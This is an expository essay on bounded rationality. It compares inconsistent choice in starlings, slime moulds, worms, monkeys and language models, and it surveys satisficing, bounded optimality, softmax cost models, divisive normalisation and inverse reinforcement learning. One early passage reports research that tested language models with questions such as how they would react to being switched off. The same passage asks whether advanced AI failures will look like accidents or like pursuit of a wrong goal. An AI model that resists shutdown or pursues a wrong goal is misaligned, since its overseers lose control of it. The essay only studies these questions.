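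Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing faults in real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being switched off. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. Their main results use a different error formula from the one in the table, but the formulas gave similar patterns.

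In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it.

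Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank on the hard questions, but bias shrank faster. Bias also shrank faster than variance in small models trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

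Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI will often look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks provide only limited support for this, because most had a clear correct answer and the researchers believe the training objectives matched what the developers intended. The researchers acknowledge that bias could come to dominate where the objective is wrong.

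Error-incoherence measures the share of a chooser's error that comes from variance, not whether its preferences are consistent. Suppose a chooser always takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and the correct ranking is A, B, C. Its preferences form a cycle, but its error-incoherence is zero because it makes the same mistake every time. The starlings that nearly always pecked the informative key would also score close to zero if the correct choice were the one that gave more food. A chooser with a stable utility function that slips in 16% of its choices between two options would score 84% by the formula in the table. The measure doesn't apply where there is no correct answer, as may be true of which of two jokes is funnier. It also differs from measures of goal-directedness, which concern how far a system's behaviour serves some goal.

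### What carries over from experiments on animals

The experimenters who tested the capuchins swapped sides after every trial, because otherwise a monkey that always went to the same side would have seemed to prefer one food. For the same reason, researchers testing language models need to vary the order of the options in a prompt, the options' labels and the wording of the question.

Repeated choice is easier to study in language models than in monkeys. The rhesus monkeys worked for months, during which their skill or tastes could have changed. A researcher can start a model from exactly the same state for each trial and, with some models, read the probability of each choice directly. But repeating a prompt shows only how the model responds to that prompt. To test whether a preference is stable, researchers have to vary the features that shouldn't matter, as Wasson and colleagues did by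 reversing the order.

Combining a model's choices across prompts is risky because different prompts can produce different preferences in the same model. With fruit flies and worms, the risk was combining individuals with different tastes, which does not arise here because copies of a model are identical.

Explanations based on hunger do not apply to language models, which have no food reserves to run down. A model's condition when it chooses depends on the text it has received, which the researcher can record in full. A biologist can ask whether a jay's odd choice would have benefited it in the forests where jays evolved, but a language model's preferences come from training, and developers can change them. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B further on choices that reflected one of two attitudes to risk, with β set at 0.0001 or 0.0045. On new menus, the two resulting models chose as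 if β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both were also less biased by position, scoring about 0.99 on identical portfolios, compared with 0.84 before.

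## Models that put the limits inside the agent

Each explanation so far applies to a particular case: hunger in starlings, interference between smells in worms, the order of the options in language models. A more general model would describe an agent's goal and its limits, and predict from them where its choices will go wrong. Such models belong to the study of *bounded rationality*, or decision-making under limits of information, time or computation.

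Latty and Beekman's slime moulds chose two foods about equally often. Adding a poor third food shifted the split between those two to about 80% and 20%. To explain this, a model must allow a third option to break a tie.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that part of what economists call an agent's environment may lie inside the agent. An animal's top speed limits what it can do, and so does how fast it can calculate. Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices work out the value and probability of every outcome. He proposed a simpler procedure, now known as *satisficing*, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, examines its options one at a time and takes the first that meets it.

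Simon's example of satisficing is someone selling a house who will accept any offer of $15,000 or more. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers may arrive one by one, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. Satisficing can also reduce the number of options an agent has to examine. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ ways to play sixteen moves, eight by each player, in the middle of a chess game. In two positions he tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one cut the number of sequences he had to examine to fewer than 100.

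A satisficer can violate completeness and still choose, because it doesn't need to rank all its options. In the 1953 draft of the paper, Simon describes someone who compares jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness. This person can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

If the aspiration level is fixed and the agent examines its options in random order, it is equally likely to choose any of the satisfactory options and rejects the others. Adding a satisfactory option reduces the choice share of each existing satisfactory option by the same fraction, while adding an unsatisfactory one changes nothing. Such an agent often misses the best option, but it obeys both the constant-ratio rule and regularity.

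A changing aspiration level can break regularity. Simon suggested that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, describe a house seller who lowers the price they will accept after a series of low bids.

Suppose a bird's acceptance level starts at 7 and falls by 2 whenever it rejects something. Offered A, worth 8, and B, worth 6, it always takes A, even if it meets B first, because it rejects B. Now add C, worth 2. If the bird meets C first and B second, it rejects C, its level falls to 5, and it takes B. This happens in one of the six possible orders, and in the other five the bird still takes A. If all orders are equally likely, adding the low-value C raises B's share of choices from 0% to 17%.

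So a poor option can help one that was previously not quite good enough. But it can't break a tie, because the agent treats two options of equal value alike whatever its level. Satisficing on a single scale of value therefore doesn't explain the slime moulds' choices.

### The best program for a given machine

Simon described how a limited agent might choose, but he gave no general standard for how well it could choose. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed one for AI. An agent has *bounded optimality* if no other program that its machine could run would do better on average in the same environments. The best program is

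l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments it may face, each with a probability, and V is the resulting average utility. The utility function describes the designer's problem, and the program need not contain it.

Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to programs instead of actions because choosing an action takes time, and often no program could find the best action soon enough. A chess program that followed every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would run out of time long before it finished.

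In one example, an agent has three decision rules. A quick rule takes 2 seconds and finds an action worth 0.2 on average, a medium rule takes 5 seconds and finds one worth 0.5, and a slow rule takes 7 seconds and finds one worth 0.7. The deadline comes at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent then takes the best action it has found. A letter-sorting machine has a similar problem, because it must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives.

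| Program | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 80% × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium rule | 50% × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow rule | 30% × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 50% × 0.2 + 30% × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 70% × 0.2 + 10% × 0.7 | 0.21 |

Running the quick rule and then the medium one is bounded-optimal, although the medium rule alone does equally well. Half the time, the deadline comes between seconds two and seven, and an agent that runs both takes the quick rule's poor action. When the deadline comes later, the agent takes an action worth 0.5, although the slow rule would have found one worth 0.7. No program built from these rules has a higher average, even though these choices would look like mistakes if judged one at a time. Because the two programs tie, two agents with the same goal, machine and environment can behave differently and do equally well on average.

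The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine. An agent that knew it had exactly 6 seconds should run only the medium rule, and one that knew it had exactly 8 seconds should run only the slow one.

A bounded-optimal agent can violate regularity. Suppose an animal has 6 seconds to choose a fruit. Tasting takes 3 seconds per fruit and judging by colour takes 2, and the animal can't combine the two methods. With two fruits, it has time to taste both and take the better one. With three, it could taste only two, which would find the best fruit two times in three. If colour identifies the best of three 80% of the time, the animal should go by colour. Now suppose fruit A is redder than fruit B but slightly worse. The animal takes B when it has only those two, but takes A when there is also a pale third fruit, so A's share of choices rises from 0% to 100%.

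By itself, the definition of bounded optimality doesn't rule out any pattern of choice. If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal however strange its choices are. Given a specific machine, set of environments and utility function, the definition rules out every program that does worse than another program the machine could run.

Finding the best program is usually hard. Russell and Subramanian proved their results for very simple agents. They could say that a best chess program exists for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, but they couldn't identify it. They therefore also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would do at least as well as any rival when run on a machine some fixed number of times faster than the rival's. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, also say that bounded optimality is often difficult to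 achieve in practice. Biologists have the further problem of not knowing which programs a starling's brain could run.

### A cost for departing from the default

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun replaced the list of programs with a single cost. Their theory first appeared in Ortega and Braun (2010), *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, and the version here follows Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Before it deliberates, the agent has a default behaviour, in which it takes each option x with probability Q(x). Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x), and the agent chooses P to maximise

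Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from Q, and it is zero if the agent keeps to its default. The resource parameter α sets how heavily deliberation is penalised. When α is very large, the penalty is close to zero and the agent takes the best option. When α is zero, the agent can't deliberate and follows its default.

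The logarithm comes from treating deliberation as a search. Ortega and colleagues require the effort of successive steps to add up, so narrowing eight equally likely options to four and then to two takes as much effort as narrowing eight to two at once. Only a logarithm meets this requirement, so each halving takes the same effort.

Softmax choice follows from the formula in four steps:

1. At the best P, moving a tiny amount of probability from one option to another can't raise the total. The gain from a little more probability must therefore be the same for every option.
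2. For option x, that gain is U(x) − (1/α)(log[P(x)/Q(x)] + 1).
3. Setting this equal to the same constant for every option and solving for P(x) shows that P(x) is proportional to Q(x)e^(αU(x)).
4. The probabilities must add up to 1, so P(x) = Q(x)e^(αU(x)) / Σ Q(y)e^(αU(y)), where the sum covers every option y on the menu.

If the default is uniform, Q cancels out and the agent follows the softmax rule, choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value.

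Suppose A has a utility of 3 and B a utility of 2, and by default the agent takes each half the time. The table shows what the agent would gain from four possible shares.

| Share of A | Expected utility | Divergence from default | Net value if α = 1 | Net value if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 73% | 2.73 | 0.11 | **2.62** | 2.69 |
| 95% | 2.95 | 0.50 | 2.45 | **2.79** |
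| 100% | 3.00 | 0.69 | 2.31 | 2.77 |

When α is 1, the agent does best by taking A 73% of the time and B 27%. When α is 3, it does best by taking A 95% of the time and B 5%. In both cases, the gain from always taking A is too small to justify the resources it would require.

An agent can produce these shares by a random form of satisficing. It draws an option from its default and accepts it with probability e^(α(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility on offer. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, it accepts A whenever it draws it, but accepts B only 37% of the time if α is 1 and 5% if α is 3. It examines about 1.5 options on average in the first case and 1.9 in the second, so it uses the additional resources to search for longer.

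Ortega and colleagues suppose that the agent simply pursues utility until something interrupts it. An outside observer can then describe the result as a trade-off between utility and computation. This is another as-if claim, like the claim that an animal maximises utility, because the agent doesn't have to calculate the trade-off itself. The supposition avoids an infinite regress, in which calculating the trade-off would take computation, weighing that computation would take more, and so on.

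### Why softmax cannot explain a decoy

With a uniform default, dividing A's share by B's gives

P(A) / P(B) = e^(α(U(A) − U(B)))

This ratio doesn't depend on the third option, so softmax with fixed values obeys the constant-ratio rule. If we add C, worth 1, to the example with α at 1, the shares become 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C. A and B both lose share, but their ratio stays at 2.72.

This version of softmax therefore can't produce any decoy effect, because it can't break regularity and two options of equal value stay tied on every menu. It can't produce a cycle either, because the better option in a pair always gets more than half the choices. It even satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The only deviations it can produce are mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in value grows.

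A default that isn't uniform adds bias. When two options have the same utility, the agent chooses them in the proportions set by its default, whatever the value of α. A language model that picks the first of two identical portfolios 95% of the time therefore has a default of 19 to 1. If α is 1, the second portfolio needs about 3 more units of utility before the model is equally likely to choose either. The constant-ratio rule still holds as long as the menu doesn't change the ratio between the options' default probabilities.

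The defaults may well change with the menu if the agent adapts to its surroundings. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, consider an agent that meets many situations and has the best default for the mixture. Suppose wet and dry days are equally common, α is 1, and a bird knows these payoffs but must pay to find out what kind of day it is:

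| | Wet day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −3 |

When only A and B are available, learning the weather isn't worth the effort, so the bird always takes A, the best default. When C is added, the bird has much more to gain from knowing the weather, and it takes C on nearly all wet days and B on nearly all dry ones. B's share rises from 0% to about 52% even though no payoff has changed, which violates regularity.

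This mechanism suits an animal that investigates more carefully when more is at stake, but it doesn't obviously suit the slime moulds, since a weak and unpopular food gave them little reason to investigate the other two more carefully.

### Divisive normalisation

A different way to break regularity is to let the menu change the values themselves. Many sensory neurons respond less to one stimulus when others are present, which keeps their activity within a limited range. In *divisive normalisation*, each option's value is divided by a constant plus the sum of all the values present:

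normalised value of option i = vᵢ / (σ + v₁ + v₂ + …)

Suppose two options have values of 10 and 8, the constant σ is 1, and the agent applies softmax with a scale of 20 to the normalised values, which are 10/19 and 8/19. Adding a third option worth 5 raises the denominator from 19 to 24.

| Original value | Normalised value and share, two options | Normalised value and share, three options |
|---|---|---|
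| 10 | 0.526, 89% | 0.417, 83% |
| 8 | 0.421, 11% | 0.333, 16% |
| 5 | – | 0.208, 1% |

The second option's share rises from about 11% to about 16%, which violates regularity. The third option is rarely chosen, but it brings the values of the other two closer together, so the agent confuses them more often. Ordinary softmax would give the same shares if its resource parameter fell from 20/19 to 20/24 when the third option was added.

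This simple version divides the value of every option on the menu by the same number, so the order of the values never changes. The worse of two options can be chosen more often than before, but not more often than the better one. Two equal options stay tied, and choices between pairs never form a cycle. Simple normalisation can explain why adding a third option makes an agent less accurate, but not why a third option broke the slime moulds' tie.

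### Normalisation in the worm's nose

*Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (Cohen, Teichman and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of this model that allows reversals. In this version, one smell weakens the response to another only if the same neuron detects both. A smell's total value is a weighted average of the responses of the neurons that detect it. The model then adds random noise of a fixed size instead of using softmax.

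Suppose two neurons detect smell A, one of them also detects smell C, and separate neurons detect smell B. Let the strengths of A, B and C be 10, 8 and 10, and let σ be 10. Without C, A's value is 10/20 = 0.50 and B's is 8/18 = 0.44, so most worms prefer A. When C is added, one of A's neurons responds at 10/30 and the other still responds at 10/20, for an average of 0.42. B's value remains 0.44, so most worms now prefer B to A, although C's value is only 0.33.

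The same circuit can produce a cycle. If the strengths are 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, C beats B by 0.50 to 0.47, and B beats A by 0.47 to 0.44. But A beats C by 0.37 to 0.36, because C shares its only neuron with A, while A also has one to itself. Circuit-specific normalisation can therefore violate transitivity as well as regularity and the constant-ratio rule. A third smell can't cause any of these violations if it affects A and B equally or shares no neurons with either.

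Cohen and colleagues tested the last two predictions by placing 200 to 400 worms on a dish and counting how many reached each smell. They relied on earlier research into which neurons detect which smells. In most cases, a third smell did not significantly change the worms' preference between the other two. But adding butanone, which shares a neuron with benzaldehyde but not with pyrazine, weakened the worms' preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine. Some other combinations of this kind reversed the worms' preference.

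Worms normally have two AWC neurons that detect different smells, and butanone affects only one of them. The researchers then tested mutants with two copies of that neuron. These mutants were more inconsistent than ordinary worms and reversed their preferences at lower doses of the third smell. When the preferred smell was one that four neurons detect, only one of which was affected by interference, ordinary worms showed no consistent violations, but the mutants did. These experiments are strong evidence that the shared neuron matters, because changing it altered the worms' consistency in the predicted direction.

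The team also considered whether avoiding benzaldehyde when butanone is present might benefit the worms, for instance because the mixture signals something harmful in the wild. This is less likely given that worms found the mixture more attractive than benzaldehyde alone, although the researchers acknowledge that they know little about the worms' natural surroundings.

The model may not apply to every agent. If similar options share a sensory pathway, a decoy should make the option it resembles less likely to be chosen, but the slime moulds chose a food more often when the decoy resembled it. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that recordings from monkeys fitted divisive normalisation when the animals chose freely between lotteries, but not when only one option could give a reward.

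In learning experiments on people, *range normalisation* fitted the results better than divisive normalisation, according to *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*. In range normalisation, an option's value depends on where it lies between the lowest and highest values present, not on how many options there are. Values of 10 and 8 become 1 and 0, but if an option worth 5 is added, they become 1 and 0.6. The top two options move closer together, as they do under divisive normalisation, so the decoy effect in the earlier example can't distinguish the two models. An experimenter could distinguish them by adding several options worth between 5 and 10. Each addition would shrink every existing value under divisive normalisation but change none of them under range normalisation. Even range normalisation did poorly on the middle of three options, so neither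 model fully explains how people value what they have learned about.

### Can a free choice of costs fit anything?

Critics can rightly object that a modeller who sets the penalties without restriction can make any behaviour look optimal. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that every behaviour maximises some objective. The modeller could assign no penalty to what the agent did and a large penalty to everything else, but this would be as empty as treating an apple as a different good whenever the alternative changes.

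Models with more principled costs are also very flexible. In models of *rational inattention*, an agent acquires information at a cost before it chooses. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) shows how to construct an information cost that reproduces the choice probabilities of any agent whose options have fixed utilities plus random noise. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) derives a family of costs by varying a single mathematical function. Fitting one of these costs to one set of choices therefore provides little evidence about whether the agent actually incurs it.

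One reply is to estimate α in one task and use it to predict choices in another. Suppose an animal chooses A over B 73% of the time, as the agent with α at 1 did. The experimenter then makes both rewards uncertain, so that each choice is rewarded only half the time. If getting no reward has a utility of 0, the difference in expected utility falls from 1 to 0.5, and the model predicts that A's share will fall to 62%. If it stays at 73%, the modeller could make the formula fit by doubling α, but would need a reason why deliberation had become easier. More time to choose would be such a reason, and the experimenter could vary that separately.

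Researchers can also estimate the shape of the cost. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) uses a family of costs in which one number, unrelated to the resource parameter above, determines how the cost rises as the agent learns more. The standard cost in economics corresponds to −1. The estimate was about 3 when the size of the cost could differ between subjects but its shape could not. The standard cost did not fit these data, which shows that an experiment can test the choice of cost.

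For divisive normalisation, the restrictions can come from anatomy. Cohen and colleagues did not fit their model's parameters to the worms' choices, but they adjusted the model after seeing some results. Interference in one AWC neuron affected the worms' preference for benzaldehyde and interference in the other did not, so they assumed that benzaldehyde's value depends mostly on the first neuron. They thought that the value of another smell, isoamyl alcohol, depends on both about equally. The model then predicted a weak violation that they had not yet looked for. Pentanedione, which only the second neuron detects, should reduce the worms' preference for isoamyl alcohol over pyrazine. They tried five concentrations and found a significant effect only at the highest. This is modest support, but the model had specified in advance which smells would interfere and which preference would weaken.

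## Telling an agent's goals from its errors

A model of a limited agent predicts behaviour from a goal and a set of limits. Someone watching a real animal sees only the behaviour and must infer the goal and limits from it. The starlings that kept pecking the informative key, for instance, could have been trying to get food and making a mistake, or they could have been successfully seeking early information about food.

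AI researchers call this backwards problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. In the inverse problem, an observer tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists independently developed very similar mathematics. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to new policies, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark. AI researchers mostly use it to train machines from human examples. Both groups usually assume that the chooser is maximising expected reward.

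### Why the observer has to assume a planner

A *planner* is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. It may maximise reward perfectly, choose by softmax, or do much worse than either. The reward an observer infers from behaviour depends on which planner the observer assumes.

The values inferred from an agent's choices depend on the choice rule it is assumed to follow. Suppose a rat in a two-armed maze goes left on 73% of trials. If it follows the softmax rule with α = 1, the left arm must be worth 1 unit more than the right. If α = 2, the difference is only half a unit. If the rat always takes the best arm, the two arms must be worth the same, because otherwise it would never enter the worse one.

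Some doubt about an agent's goals remains even when the observer knows how the agent plans. A perfect maximiser behaves the same way if we double all its rewards or add 5 to each, but this is harmless because it still ranks its options in the same order. We may also not know what the reward is for, which is more serious. Suppose a bird gets food on half its pecks at a key. It might value every peck at 1, or it might value a peck that brings food at 2 and a peck that brings nothing at 0. The average is 1 in both cases, so we can't tell which is true from its pecking. If the experimenter then lowers the chance of food to 10%, a peck is still worth 1 to a bird that likes pecking but only 0.2 on average to a bird that likes food. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can remove ambiguities of this kind by watching a perfect maximiser in enough different environments.

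### An animal that always turns left

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn when the planner is also unknown. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Take an animal that always turns left in a two-armed maze. All of these accounts fit:

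| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Why the animal turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Left has the higher reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Left has the lower reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | It turns left whatever the rewards are |
| Maximiser that confuses the arms | 0 | 1 | It wants the right arm and takes the left one for it |

If π is the behaviour, p the planner and R the reward function, the observer learns only that

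p(R) = π

The planner and the reward function together produce the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three such pairs for any behaviour. For the maximiser, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the minimiser, we reverse the sign of every reward. For the habit, we set every reward to 0 and let the planner be a rule that does whatever the agent does. We can construct the maximiser's reward function for any behaviour, so we learn nothing about the agent's goals from it, just as we can make any choices fit utility maximisation by counting Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple as different goods.

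Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the animal. Suppose a helper must put it in the left or right arm, and the true reward for each arm lies between −1 and 1. If the helper chooses left and the true rewards are −1 for left and 1 for right, the animal gets 2 units less than it would have got on the right, the largest possible loss. The helper could reduce the worst-case average loss to 1 unit by tossing a coin, but could not reduce it further. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally in 2017 that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

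### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would pick out the right pair. They measured each pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces an animal's behaviour in every situation is 10,000 bits long. Their argument then runs as follows:

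1. Anyone who has a program for a planner and a reward function can produce the behaviour by adding an instruction to apply one to the other. If that instruction takes 50 bits, no pair that fits the behaviour can be shorter than 9,950 bits.
2. Anyone who has a program for the behaviour can turn it into the maximiser, the minimiser or the habit with a few more instructions. If those also take 50 bits, none of these pairs is longer than 10,050 bits.
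3. All three are therefore within 100 bits of the simplest pair possible, whatever the animal's real goal is.
4. Reversing both a planner and its reward function adds little more than two minus signs. The real pair and its exact opposite are therefore almost equally simple.

This holds even for an agent that does consist of a simple planner and a simple goal. A chess program's search procedure and its goal of winning take far less space to describe than a list of its moves in every position. But the shortest description of a habit that reproduces those moves would contain the same procedure and goal, and would differ only in labelling the result a habit.

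Program lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the real pair is a single character, but they would need to know the real pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the habit runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than these three, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, and people disagree about which choices are biased. The argument may be weaker for a worm, which presumably has fewer biases to specify. But if the sensible pair is simpler than they think, it is still only as simple as the others, so a preference for simplicity would not select it.

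### What would break the tie

A maximiser of a reward and a minimiser of its negative do the same thing in every situation, so there is no need to tell them apart just to predict what the animal will do. The difference matters when working out what would be good for the animal, or what it would do if it stopped making mistakes.

One way to tell an agent's goals from its errors is to make assumptions about its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as choosing well and observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. But in one study Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in another people disagreed about which answer to one of Allais's choice problems was rational.

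Our intuitions are even weaker evidence about the goals of a starling or a slime mould. They come from dealing with people, and we have no record of successful guesses about slime moulds to check them against. Biologists often rely on natural selection instead and assume that an animal's reward is food or energy. This may be a sensible guess, but selection acts only on what animals do, so it can't distinguish between combinations of goals and errors that produce the same behaviour. An animal that wanted to starve but always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as one that wanted food.

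Experimenters can also change the environment. If they move food to the right arm and the animal follows it, the animal does not simply like the left arm. But it may want food and choose well, want to go hungry and always do the opposite of what it wants, or have a habit of walking towards food. The same three pairs of goal and planner can be constructed to fit the results of any number of further experiments. Changing the environment helps much more if we have already chosen a type of planner, as with the bird that might like either pecking or food. It is also easier to do with animals and computer programs than with people.

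Looking inside an agent can help reveal its goal when its actions don't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong poker hand and must call or fold against Bob, who might have a stronger one. She calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident play that he will win. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could tell the two apart by checking whether the code calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

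That works only if we know what the parts of the program stand for, and the same is true of nerve cells. Recordings from the left-turning animal might show that it compares two quantities before each turn, which would be evidence against a fixed habit. We would still have to establish whether a high signal meant something good or bad. Researchers can inspect a program more completely than a brain, but they face the same problem when the program's variables have no labels.

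Finally, an observer can study cases where the goal is already known. An experimenter who has withheld water from a mouse has good reason to think that it wants water. If thirsty mice reliably take a certain kind of wrong turn, the observer can allow for such turns when studying a mouse whose goal is unknown. This works only if that mouse turns goals into behaviour in the same way as the thirsty mice. It also depends on the assumption that thirsty mice want water, which few people would dispute.

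### When the assumed planner is wrong

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning choose between goals that explain an agent's behaviour equally well by assuming a model of how the agent plans. This works only if the model is close enough to how the agent really plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how close it has to be.

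One of their main results concerns softmax choice. In a task with several steps, this means that the chance of taking action a in situation s is proportional to

e^(αQ(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect, now and later, if it takes that action. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an observer assumes this rule with some value of α and has unlimited data. Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward is certain to rank every possible way of behaving correctly if the agent really follows the softmax rule, even if the observer has the wrong α. If the agent follows any other rule, there is no such guarantee.

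A hypothetical monkey likes grapes best, then apples, then carrots, but because of some quirk it takes grapes 80% of the time, apples 5% and carrots 15%. An observer who assumes softmax choice will correctly infer that it likes grapes best, but will wrongly infer that it prefers carrots to apples. This mistake matters only when there are no grapes. Skalse and Abate showed that such an observer will identify the agent's top choice even if the agent doesn't follow softmax, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. If the starlings wanted only food, they failed even this condition, since they nearly always took the key with less food.

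Skalse and Abate proved that when an observer infers an agent's goals by assuming it chooses perfectly, but the agent chooses in any other way, the inferred goals are not guaranteed to identify the behaviour that best serves the agent's real goals. Even if the assumption is true, watching an animal always take grapes over apples and carrots doesn't show whether it prefers apples to carrots.

The observer also has to know how much the agent discounts the future, and a small mistake about this can have large effects. Suppose the observer thinks that each second of delay reduces a reward to 91% of its value, when the true figure is 90%. Suppose also that the animal's reward function might include 91 units for landing on a perch and a penalty of 100 for leaving it a second later. At the observer's rate these two items cancel, since 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0, so the observer would conclude that the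 animal's behaviour can't show whether they belong there. At the true rate the visit is worth 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1 unit. If both items were a hundred times larger, they would still cancel at the observer's rate, but the visit would be worth 100 units to the animal, perhaps more than any meal.

Skalse and Abate measured such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where their rankings can be exact opposites. If the assumed discount rate or model of how actions change the world was even slightly wrong, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5. This is the worst case, and a method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to choose the peculiar reward for the perch. But researchers seldom know an animal's discount rate exactly, and starlings seem to ignore the time between trials.

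### What worms seem to want on a temperature gradient

*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 nerve cells. On a surface that is warmer at one end, worms raised at 20°C with food head for that temperature, while worms kept at 20°C without food avoid it. The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on such a surface and tracked them for an hour.

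They assumed that a worm would keep moving as before, with some random variation, unless it made an effort to change. They also assumed that it balanced reward against this effort in the best possible way. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ is then proportional to

P(s′ | s) × e^(v(s′))

where P is the chance of that move without effort and v(s′) is the value of being in the new state, including what the worm can expect afterwards. This has the same form as Ortega and Braun's formula, with the worm's unforced movement as the default. A state consisted of the temperature and how fast it was changing. Because the data were noisy, the researchers also required similar states to have similar values.

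The fed worms valued a steady 20°C most. Below 20°C they favoured rising temperatures, and above it falling ones. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. The starved worms valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it, and their values did not depend in the same way on whether the temperature was rising or falling. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, so they did not mistake an effect of hunger for an error.

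The researchers checked the results in several ways. A model that included both temperature and its rate of change was better than a model with temperature alone at predicting movements left out of the fitting (p = 0.0002). Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered near 20°C. The method also recovered values they had built into artificial data. When they removed a pair of neurons known to respond to changes in temperature, the worms moved towards the cold and the rate of change no longer affected the inferred values.

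The neuron experiment is good evidence about what information the worms use. None of the checks shows that worms want to be at 20°C, because a worm with a fixed set of reflexes could pass them all. The values also depend on the assumed default, which is how likely a worm is to make a given move without effort. Suppose a worm moves into warmer surroundings 73% of the time. If the default is 50%, the warmer state is worth 1 unit more than the cooler one, but if the default is 60%, the difference is only about 0.6. The researchers also suggest that fed worms head for 20°C because they have learned to associate it with food, in which case their goal may be food rather than the temperature.

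### Rewards inferred from mice

Measurements inside the animal could provide a more independent check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used recordings of mice exploring an arena where they received no external reward. Jeffrey Markowitz and colleagues had measured dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, in part of the mice's brains. They had also found that a simulated agent reproduced the mice's sequences of movements when it treated dopamine as its reward.

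Wu and colleagues divided the mice's behaviour into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred how rewarding it was to switch from one to another. They let the reward for the same switch vary at random, and assumed that mice avoid risk but behave somewhat unpredictably. The average inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, although the dopamine measurements were not used to fit the rewards.

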